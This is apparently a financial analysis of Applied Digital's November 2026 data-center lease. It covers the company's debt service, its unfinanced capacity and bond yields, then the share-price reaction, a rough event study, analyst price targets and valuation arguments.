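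Until May 2027, coupon payments will amount to almost 90% of the rent. Applied Digital can make some of them from money it borrowed for that purpose, because much of the interest is on buildings that haven't opened. Money borrowed for one purpose can't be spent freely on another, so the company can't treat all of its $2.95 billion of cash as available for the building it leased out in November. Much of that cash probably belongs to subsidiaries that must spend it on their own projects.

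The position improves quickly if the buildings open on time, even after the company borrows more. Hyperscaler B has leased 660 MW that the four note issues don't cover. If that capacity costs $12 million per megawatt and the company borrows 80% of the total at 8.5%, interest would rise by about $540 million, to $1.14 billion a year. That is a little less than half of the $2.36 billion of rent due in fiscal 2029, which is comfortable if there are no long delays. These figures exclude the rent and debt from the November lease.

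The principal is a bigger problem, because the company has to repay $2.35 billion in 2030 and $5.23 billion in 2031, unless it pays some of that early. Tenants owe about $9.1 billion in total by May 2031. Paying about $2.8 billion of coupons would leave at most $6.3 billion, before operating costs and interest on new debt, to repay $7.6 billion of principal. Applied Digital will have to replace most of these notes with new loans.

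It will probably face the same task at the November building. Five-year notes sold in 2027 would fall due in 2032, with about 14 years left in the tenant's base term. By then the building would be finished and an investment-grade company would be paying rent, so new lenders might well accept a lower rate. At 6%, interest on $1.44 billion would be $86 million a year, compared with $122 million at 8.5%. But the company can't lock in that saving today, and if bond investors are as nervous as they were in late 2026, it could end up paying more.

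### Two figures for one quarter's interest

Prior puts Applied Digital's interest expense for the quarter to August 31 at $77.4 million, while Scott puts it at $113.1 million. Both compare it with base rent of $65.8 million, and neither explains what its interest figure includes.

Based on the coupons, the larger number appears close to the total interest on the debt. If the June notes were outstanding for about two and a half months of the quarter, the three issues then in existence would have accrued about $114 million in interest.

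The smaller number is $35.7 million lower, and two ordinary accounting steps could explain the difference. US rules generally require a company to add interest on a building under construction to the building's cost instead of expensing it immediately. Companies also often subtract the interest they earn on cash from their interest expense. A cash balance of $2.95 billion would earn $35.7 million a quarter at about 4.8% a year, or at a lower rate if the balance was larger earlier in the quarter. The published figures don't show which adjustment Prior's number reflects.

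Interest exceeded rent on either measure, mostly because the company borrowed for buildings before they opened. The notes for CoreWeave's first two buildings cost about $54 million a quarter in interest. Those buildings brought in nearly all of the $65.8 million of rent, even though the second wasn't yet fully open. In fiscal 2028, when both will be open all year, CoreWeave's minimum rent on them will be $372 million, compared with $217 million of interest on their notes.

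Total revenue is a poor guide to whether Applied Digital can pay its lenders. Revenue for the quarter was $341.9 million (Pawar, 2026, *Applied Digital Corporation Q1 FY2027 Earnings*), so base rent made up only 19% of it. The segment that includes the AI campuses earned $262.6 million, and 24/7 Wall St. attributes its growth to fit-out services, which prepare the buildings for tenants' equipment. Fit-out income depends on how much of this work is under way, while rent continues for 15 years or more. Much of the fit-out income also presumably goes straight to suppliers.

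### The financing still to find

On November 2, Cummins said about 800 MW of the company's 1.4 GW construction program lacked committed financing. He told analysts that tenants rated AA or better had already leased that capacity, according to Prior.

The 800 MW is almost certainly the capacity of hyperscaler B's three campuses. Applied Digital had sold notes for all 400 MW that CoreWeave leases and for hyperscaler A's 200 MW. That left Delta Forge 1, Polaris Forge 3 and Delta Forge 2, which total 810 MW. Meta, which is probably hyperscaler B, had an S&P rating of AA- at the end of 2025, so "AA or better" is accurate only if it means the broad AA category.

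The 800 MW doesn't include the November lease, because Cummins gave that figure three weeks before Applied Digital announced the lease, and the 1.4 GW total matches the leases signed by June. The new lease added 150 MW to the capacity that needed financing, and the December notes then covered 150 MW at Delta Forge 1.

| | Capacity without project debt |
|---|---|
| November 2, 2026 | 810 MW |
| After the November 23 lease | 960 MW |
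| After the December notes | 810 MW |

At $12 million per megawatt, building 810 MW would cost about $9.7 billion, including whatever Applied Digital has already spent. If the company financed 80% of that with debt, it would need about $7.8 billion of loans or notes and $1.9 billion of equity. The debt would be more than the company raised in its four bond sales.

Saidal Mohmand, the chief financial officer, expects the company to arrange project debt in early 2027, according to Scott. It isn't clear whether that plan includes the November building. Polaris Forge 3 probably comes first, since it is due to open in the second half of 2027 and needs the money sooner. But even a 14-month build would have to start by about the end of April 2027 to finish by June 2028, so Applied Digital can't wait until late 2027 to arrange project debt for the November building unless it starts construction with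 a bridge loan or its own cash.

Applied Digital may not always be able to sell bonds when it needs money. High-yield bond sales for AI projects had paused for about two months before Applied Digital and TeraWulf launched theirs on December 7, according to Ad Valorem. High-yield bonds, or junk bonds, are rated below investment grade. Ad Valorem also reports that Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast for neoclouds' capital spending in 2027 through 2030 by 40%, to $754.8 billion, partly because of the high cost of debt. Neoclouds are companies such as CoreWeave that specialize in renting out AI computing.

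Cummins objects to investors putting Applied Digital in that group. "We're effectively a highly technical real estate business," he told an interviewer on November 2. He has a point about Applied Digital's revenue, which comes from long leases and doesn't depend directly on the price of AI computing. But both kinds of company have to sell bonds to many of the same investors, and if a neocloud stops expanding, Applied Digital has one fewer possible tenant.

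### Does a strong tenant bring cheaper debt?

In theory, a tenant with stronger credit should lower Applied Digital's borrowing costs, and the first two bond sales seemed to confirm this. On $1.44 billion of debt, the difference in yield between the first CoreWeave notes and the hyperscaler A notes would come to about $40 million a year.

The next two sales don't fit the theory. In June, Applied Digital borrowed at 7% for a building that CoreWeave had leased, slightly below the rate it had paid when hyperscaler A was the tenant. Stan (2026), in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*, presents the sale as a sign of how fast investors were changing their view of AI debt. In December, with Meta's subsidiary as the tenant, the company had to offer 9.6%.

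Most of these swings came from the market. By early November, higher US government bond yields and wider credit spreads (the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay) had raised borrowing costs, according to Prior. A fair comparison of two tenants would therefore use borrowing rates from the same day. CoreWeave's own bonds were yielding close to 18% in late November, so Applied Digital would probably have paid much more than 9.6% to finance a building leased to CoreWeave in December, if it could have borrowed at all.

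Until a building opens, lenders also depend on Applied Digital to finish it, whatever the tenant's credit rating. That may be why debt tied to a lease with one of the world's richest companies still carried a junk-bond yield. The November tenant's credit will probably help Applied Digital most after 2028, when it refinances.

The tenant at TeraWulf's Kentucky project, the AI developer Anthropic, lacks a strong investment-grade rating, so Google has agreed to guarantee the rent until Anthropic has held one for three months, according to Ad Valorem. Applied Digital doesn't need such a guarantee for the November lease, as long as the company with the investment-grade rating is itself liable for the rent.

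Scott argues that the rate on Applied Digital's next debt sale would be decisive. A rate near 7% would support the optimistic view of the shares, while one near 9.25% would send much more of the contracted revenue to lenders. The December coupon fell between those two rates, but the yield was much closer to November 2025's roughly 10% than to June's 7%.

### What is left for shareholders

At 7% interest, repaying $1.44 billion of debt with interest over the full 18 years would take about $2.6 billion, or 48%, of the November lease's $5.4 billion in rent. At 9.25%, it would take about $3.0 billion, or 56%. Scott's warning is right in direction, but a higher rate doesn't by itself make the lease unprofitable.

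Equity is the greater threat to existing shareholders. If Applied Digital raised the building's $360 million by selling shares at $12.22, the closing price on the day after the announcement, it would have to issue about 29 million shares. That would add about 10% to the 297.1 million outstanding at the end of August. At the October 7 price of $23.81, it would have needed to issue about 15 million.

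Raising the equity for all 810 MW by issuing shares would be much harder. At $12.22 a share, raising $1.9 billion would take about 159 million new shares, increasing the share count by more than half. Applied Digital is very unlikely to do this while Macquarie's facility is available. But Macquarie's 12.75% is more than the November building would earn on its cost in the first year, after operating costs, so shareholders would at first pay Macquarie partly out of the gain from cheaper debt.

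Payments to other owners already seem significant. In the quarter to August, the company's net loss was $184.1 million, but the loss attributable to ordinary shareholders was $237.1 million, according to Pawar. Returns to preferred investors probably explain most of the $53 million difference.

Over three months, analysts' average forecast for fiscal 2028 fell from earnings of $0.13 a share to a loss of $0.78, Prior reports. Scott writes that they expect losses through fiscal 2029. These losses include depreciation, which spreads a building's cost over its useful life and uses no cash when it is recorded. A data center can therefore run at an accounting loss while collecting enough rent to pay its lenders.

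For shareholders, much of the value of the November lease comes near its end. If Applied Digital repaid the loan over the base term, it would own a debt-free building in 2046, along with a grid connection that might be worth more than the building. A tenant that renewed would then pay an average of about $487 million a year, and no project lender would have to be paid first. An investor who buys the stock for that outcome is relying on a renewal decision almost 20 years away, and on the company not issuing too many shares before then.

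## How the share price reacted

Applied Digital's shares closed at $13.82 on Monday, November 23, 2026, the day the company announced the lease. That was 20% above Friday's close of $11.49. On Tuesday they fell to $12.22, losing more than two-thirds of the gain. Other AI stocks rose and fell by similar amounts on those two days, so the lease may have had little effect on either move.

### From $49.65 to $11.49

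| Date | Share price | Below the May high |
|---|---|---|
| May 28, 2026 | $49.65 | |
| October 7 | $23.81 | 52% |
| October 23 | $18.25 | 63% |
| November 19 | about $14.00 | 72% |
| November 20 | $11.49 | 77% |
| November 23 | $13.82 | 72% |
| November 24 | $12.22 | 75% |

Prior calls the May figure the highest price in a year and Friday's close the lowest. Sirois (2026), in *I'm Treating Applied Digital Like a Long-Term Call Option*, puts the high at $50.73, which is probably an intraday price. The November 19 price is calculated from the 18% fall that Scott reports for the next day. The October 23 close comes from Moadel (2026), in *Applied Digital Is Down 33% in a Month*.

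Monday's headlines gave different gains because reporters checked the price at different times. *Applied Digital vermietet Rechenzentrum für 5,4 Mrd. Dollar* (Seyfferth, 2026) reported a 23% rise early in the US session, and International Business Times reported a 26% rise. The shares peaked at about $15.05, up 31%, and closed on Tuesday 19% below that peak.

Press coverage of the lease reports the share price only up to that close. Applied Digital sold notes two weeks later, and their high yield probably did not help the price.

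### Why AI shares fell in November

Applied Digital's shares were falling well before November. In mid-October JPMorgan downgraded the company's bonds, and investors were moving out of AI developers that rely on debt, according to *Applied Digital Sinks 4% as Rotation Out of Debt-Funded AI Builders Extends* (Moadel, 2026).

The selling became much broader in November. Troise and Veiga (2026), in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, cite doubts that AI companies can justify their market values and heavy spending. They also mention midterm election wins, in state and federal races, by candidates who want to slow data center construction. Prior (2026), in *AI Data Center Stocks Crater On Nebius Outlook And Nvidia Uncertainty*, reports that a disappointing outlook from Nebius, which rents out AI computing, added to the losses.

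Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, faced uncertainty about its leadership after its co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive on November 12 amid a personal scandal that raised national-security questions. On November 20, Nvidia's shares fell 14% after reports that the SEC was examining its accounting, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). CoreWeave fell 12% that day, and the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.3%.

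Investors were also worried about high interest rates. The ten-year US Treasury yield closed above 5% on November 19, and they expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates again in December. Rates can't explain the next day's crash, though, because yields fell as investors looked for somewhere safe to put their money.

Debt makes a fall like this worse for Applied Digital's shareholders. If a company owns campuses worth $10 billion and owes $6 billion, its shares are worth $4 billion. A 10% fall in the value of the campuses cuts the value of the shares by $1 billion, or 25%.

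### What happened on Monday

Nvidia announced at 8:55 a.m. New York time on November 23, before the stock market opened, that its board had reinstated Huang. *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* (Hong, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares rose 31.5%, adding nearly $1 trillion to its value. The Nasdaq Composite rose 6.5%. AP's *US stocks surge after Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia’s CEO* (2026) notes that futures prices had pointed to a recovery before the news.

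Oracle gave investors a second reason to buy AI stocks when it announced that it had all the money it needed for its contract to supply OpenAI with computing power. Its shares rose 12.3%. The announcement was reassuring for companies like Applied Digital, whose investors were worried about how it would pay for its buildings.

Applied Digital's lease was also public by early in the session. All three pieces of news reached investors at about the same time, so the timing of the share price moves can't separate their effects.

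### An event study, roughly

An event study estimates how much of a share's move came from one piece of news. Analysts first work out how the share usually moves with the market or with similar companies. If it normally rises 2% when an index rises 1%, and the index rises 3% on the day of the news, the predicted rise is 6%. If the share actually rises 10%, the remaining 4 percentage points are the "abnormal return", the part the news may explain.

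A proper study would estimate the usual link from several months of daily prices. The next table uses only a few days that made the news, so its estimate is much rougher.

| Day in 2026 | Applied Digital | Similar companies |
|---|---|---|
| October 5 | −4% | IREN −4%, Cipher −4% |
| October 16 | −4% | TeraWulf −3%, Core Scientific −2% |
| October 20 | +8% | TeraWulf +6%, IREN +6% |
| November 20, from the open to midday | −12.8% | Cipher −13.1%, IREN −11.6% |
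| November 23, at the close | +20.3% | IREN +23.5%, CoreWeave +22.4% |
| November 24, to mid-afternoon | −11% | IREN −12%, CoreWeave −13% |

The October 5 row is a useful precedent because Applied Digital's shares fell along with its competitors' even though it had just brought 75 MW into service at Polaris Forge 1 (Moadel, 2026, *Applied Digital Falls 4% Despite Bringing 75 MW Online*). The October 20 figures are from Prior (2026), *AI Infrastructure Stocks Stage Sharp Rebound*, and the November 20 figures are from 24/7 Wall St. (2026), *Applied Digital (APLD) Stock Falls 12.8% Today*. IREN's and CoreWeave's closing moves on the day of the lease are from 24/7 Wall St. (2026), *NVIDIA Surges 31% as Jensen Huang Returns as CEO on November 23*. The November 24 moves are calculated from Monday's closes and the prices Moadel gives for Tuesday afternoon.

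On most of these days, Applied Digital's share price moved about as much as its competitors' or somewhat more. On November 23, it rose slightly less than theirs. The table below shows what different assumptions about the usual relationship between these moves imply for that day.

| Assumed link | Predicted rise | Left over for the lease |
|---|---|---|
| Same move as CoreWeave | 22.4% | −2 points |
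| Same move as IREN | 23.5% | −3 points |
| 1.33 times IREN's move, as on October 20 | 31% | −11 points |
| 3.4 times the Nasdaq's move, as on November 20 | 22% | −2 points |
| 2 times the Nasdaq's move | 13% | +7 points |

Only the last row, which assumes the stock moves twice as much as the index, leaves any of Monday's gain for the lease to explain. That multiple looks low, because the stock had just fallen 3.4 times as much as the index. The lease probably added little or nothing to the gain.

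Tuesday's trading supports that estimate. If the lease had raised investors' valuation of Applied Digital, its shares should have kept some of their lead over competitors' shares when the wider rally faded. From Friday's close to Tuesday afternoon, Applied Digital and CoreWeave each gained 7%, and IREN gained 9%.

This method may understate the lease's effect. CoreWeave and IREN buy Nvidia's chips, while Applied Digital only houses them, so Huang's return may have mattered more to those two. The lease may also have lifted competitors' shares by showing that hyperscalers were still signing long contracts in a bad month.

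A single day is also a poor test for such a volatile stock. As of late September, Applied Digital's shares had moved by more than 5% on 99 days in the past year, according to StockStory's *Why Applied Digital (APLD) Stock Is Trading Lower Today* (2026). That is about two trading days in five. If the moves followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 6% a day. Even if the market explained half of the variance, the rest would have a standard deviation of about 4%, so an effect smaller than about 8% would be hard to tell from chance.

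Investors may also have expected a lease, since Applied Digital had forecast in October expansion leases at rents more than 15% higher. The higher rent in this lease was in line with that forecast, and an event study measures only the reaction to unexpected news.

### What the lease could add for shareholders

Monday's gain of $2.33 a share added about $690 million to Applied Digital's market value, based on the 297.1 million shares outstanding at the end of August. The share count is probably slightly higher now, since the $4.18 billion market value that Sirois gives implies about 302 million shares, which would make the gain about $700 million. About $220 million of the gain remained after Tuesday's fall.

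Most of the lease's $5.4 billion of rent will go to builders, lenders and other investors, so the total shouldn't be compared with that gain. The estimate below assumes a $1.8 billion building that opens in May 2028, rent that starts at $231 million and rises 3% a year, and operating costs of 10% of rent. Applied Digital's latest results support the 10% figure, since Sirois reports that the company kept 89% of its base rent after operating costs.

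The two columns use the average financing costs worked out earlier, with debt at 7% and at the December yield.

| | Financing at 8.2% | Financing at 10.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Value at opening of 18 years' rent, after operating costs | $2.35 billion | $2.03 billion |
| Construction cost, including financing during the build | $1.89 billion | $1.91 billion |
| Surplus at opening | $460 million | $120 million |
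| Surplus discounted to November 2026 | $410 million | $100 million |
| Surplus per share | $1.38 | $0.35 |

On these assumptions, the committed rent would add between 3% and 12% to Friday's market value of $3.4 billion. Some of that would go to Macquarie if its 15% stake in the data center business covers this building. If the building cost $15 million per megawatt instead of $12 million, the surplus would disappear at the lower rate and become a loss of about $310 million at the higher one.

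The renewals could be worth more than the surplus from the base term. If the tenant were certain to stay for all 33 years and Applied Digital spent nothing on refurbishment, the extra years would add about $760 million at the lower rate and $470 million at the higher one. Neither condition is realistic, but even a 50% chance of renewal would roughly double the value of the lease at the lower rate.

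The lease could therefore justify all of Monday's gain only with cheap financing and a good chance of renewal. The $220 million of that gain left on Tuesday is well within the range for the base term alone. But competitors that hadn't signed a lease kept similar gains, so the match is probably a coincidence.

### Reactions to earlier leases

Reports of how the share price reacted to Applied Digital's earlier leases mix prices from different times of day. Relatively few people trade before the market opens or after it closes, so those prices can change a lot by the end of the next session.

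| Lease | Base-term value | Reported rise | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $5.0 billion | 4% | Before the market opened |
| October 2025 | $5.0 billion | 6.1% | The next afternoon |
| April 2026 | $7.5 billion | 14% | Time not given |
| June 2026 | $5.2 billion | More than 8% | After hours |
| June 2026 | $5.2 billion | More than 11% | Before the market opened |
| June 2026 | $5.2 billion | 7.8% | Time not given |
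| November 2026 | $5.4 billion | Up to 31% | During trading |
| November 2026 | $5.4 billion | 20% | At the close |

For the October lease, the first figure comes from Kachwala's report for Reuters and the second from StockStory (2025). The April figure comes from *Applied Digital Surges 14% on a $7.5B Hyperscaler Lease* (Asuncion, 2026). The three June figures come, in order, from TechNews' *與雲端巨頭簽 15 年長約 APLD 盤後股價飆逾 8%* (2026), Parameter and Prior. No comparable figure is available for the May lease, but the brokerage Needham raised its price target to $66 after that announcement, according to Invezz (2026).

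November's rise was by far the largest in percentage terms, partly because the company's market value had fallen so much. The premarket price of $45.69 reported by Parameter implies that the shares closed at about $41 before the June announcement. A 7.8% rise from there would have added about $950 million to the company's market value at the August share count, more than November's 20% gain did.

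These figures are not adjusted for the overall market's move on the same day. Applied Digital's shares had already risen more than 325% that year before the October 2025 lease, so investors may have expected good news. The reactions are too inconsistent to show what a new lease is normally worth to shareholders.

### Why analysts cut their targets

An analyst's price target is an estimate of what a share will be worth, usually in a year. On the day of the announcement, the investment firm Lucid Capital kept its Buy rating on Applied Digital but cut its target from $83 to $40, which was still more than three times Tuesday's closing price. Roth Capital lowered its target from $35 to $28 the next day, though it welcomed the lease's higher rent per megawatt.

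An analyst's price target can fall on a day of good news because it also depends on other factors. For example, an analyst might expect a company to earn $1.5 billion a year from its buildings and value it at 20 times those earnings, or $30 billion. After subtracting $10 billion of debt, the shares are worth $20 billion, or about $67 each if there are 300 million of them.

A new lease then adds $200 million of yearly earnings and $1.8 billion of debt. If nothing else changes, the price target rises to $74. But if the market has fallen and the analyst now values the earnings at only 15 times and expects 30 million more shares, the target drops to about $42. These invented numbers illustrate how a good lease and a 38% cut can appear in the same research note.

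Analysts also don't revise their price targets every day. Lucid's $83 target was far above any price Applied Digital had reached in the past year, so it probably dated from before the worst of the fall. The lease gave Lucid a reason to update all its assumptions at once.

Analysts had responded very differently in June, when the shares were above $40. After the Delta Forge 2 lease, Needham raised its target from $66 to $83 and Lake Street raised its target from $70 to $90, according to Asianet Newsable. Needham's John Todaro wrote that he was "pleasantly surprised" by the pace of new leases, according to Invezz's *Applied Digital stock jumps on $5.2B AI lease* (2026). By November 24, Needham's target was down to $70, the same as JonesTrading's. Both firms repeated their Buy ratings that day.

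Price targets of $28 to $70 for a $12 stock are not much help to an investor. Redburn came closest with a target of $22. It started covering the company in September with a Neutral rating, warning about construction, power supply and the difficulty of turning planned sites into leases.

### Is the stock cheap?

Sirois, who owns the shares and keeps buying more, argues that they are undervalued. Applied Digital's market value of $4.18 billion was less than 12% of the roughly $36 billion its tenants owed under the earlier leases. Sirois compares the stock to a call option, the right to buy something later at a fixed price. An option's buyer can lose only what it cost but may gain many times that amount.

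The evidence supports much of the optimistic case. No tenant is known to have canceled a lease while the shares fell by three-quarters. Applied Digital signed a new lease during the sell-off, on better terms than it had received from earlier hyperscalers. Rental income should also rise quickly as buildings open. Barclays analysts thought the risks facing the industry would make AI construction "slower and more selective rather than derail it", according to AP.

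But Sirois compares the value of the shares with rent before discounting or operating costs. At an 8% discount rate, the rent on the earlier leases was worth roughly $20 billion, or about $18 billion after operating costs. The company had $6.3 billion of debt, and building the three campuses that had no project debt in early November would cost up to $9.7 billion. Subtracting both leaves about $2 billion. This assumes the company's cash will pay to finish the buildings it has already financed, and it leaves out preferred investors' claims.

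The true figure could be higher, since Applied Digital has already paid for some of the work on those three campuses. Even so, the market value doesn't look obviously too low based on the committed rent alone. Shareholders are also paying for possible renewals, sites without tenants and leases the company may sign later. The option comparison is better than the arithmetic behind it, because shareholders get only what remains after everyone else is paid, and a small change in the campuses' value can multiply that amount or wipe it out.

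Scott's valuation has a similar problem. At Monday's close, the shares traded at 4.1 times forward sales (the revenue analysts expect over the next year), compared with a three-year average of 11. That ratio ignores debt. Adding the company's debt and subtracting its cash raises it to about 7.4. Sales are also a poor measure for this company because more than half of its latest quarterly revenue, $183.5 million, came from fit-out work, according to Moadel.

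Scott also argues that Lucid's $40 target depends mainly on rent arriving on time and doesn't require a higher multiple. But $40 is about six times the revenue analysts expect in fiscal 2028, while the $12.22 share price was only about 1.8 times that revenue. If the shares still traded at 4.1 times forward sales when fiscal 2028 began, they would be worth about $27, so reaching $40 by then would also require a higher multiple.

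Sceptics point mostly to timing and financing. Prior describes the $41 billion as only potential income until most of the buildings are open. Sirois counts 292 million shares, up from 201 million, so each share now has a smaller claim on any profit.

Higher borrowing costs alone could outweigh the new lease's value to shareholders. Applied Digital may need to borrow about $7.8 billion for the capacity that has no debt financing yet. At December's 9.6% yield rather than June's 7%, it would pay about $200 million more interest a year. The company might be able to refinance at a lower rate after five years. The extra interest until then has a present value of about $800 million at an 8% discount rate, roughly twice the higher estimate of what the November lease's committed rent is worth to shareholders.
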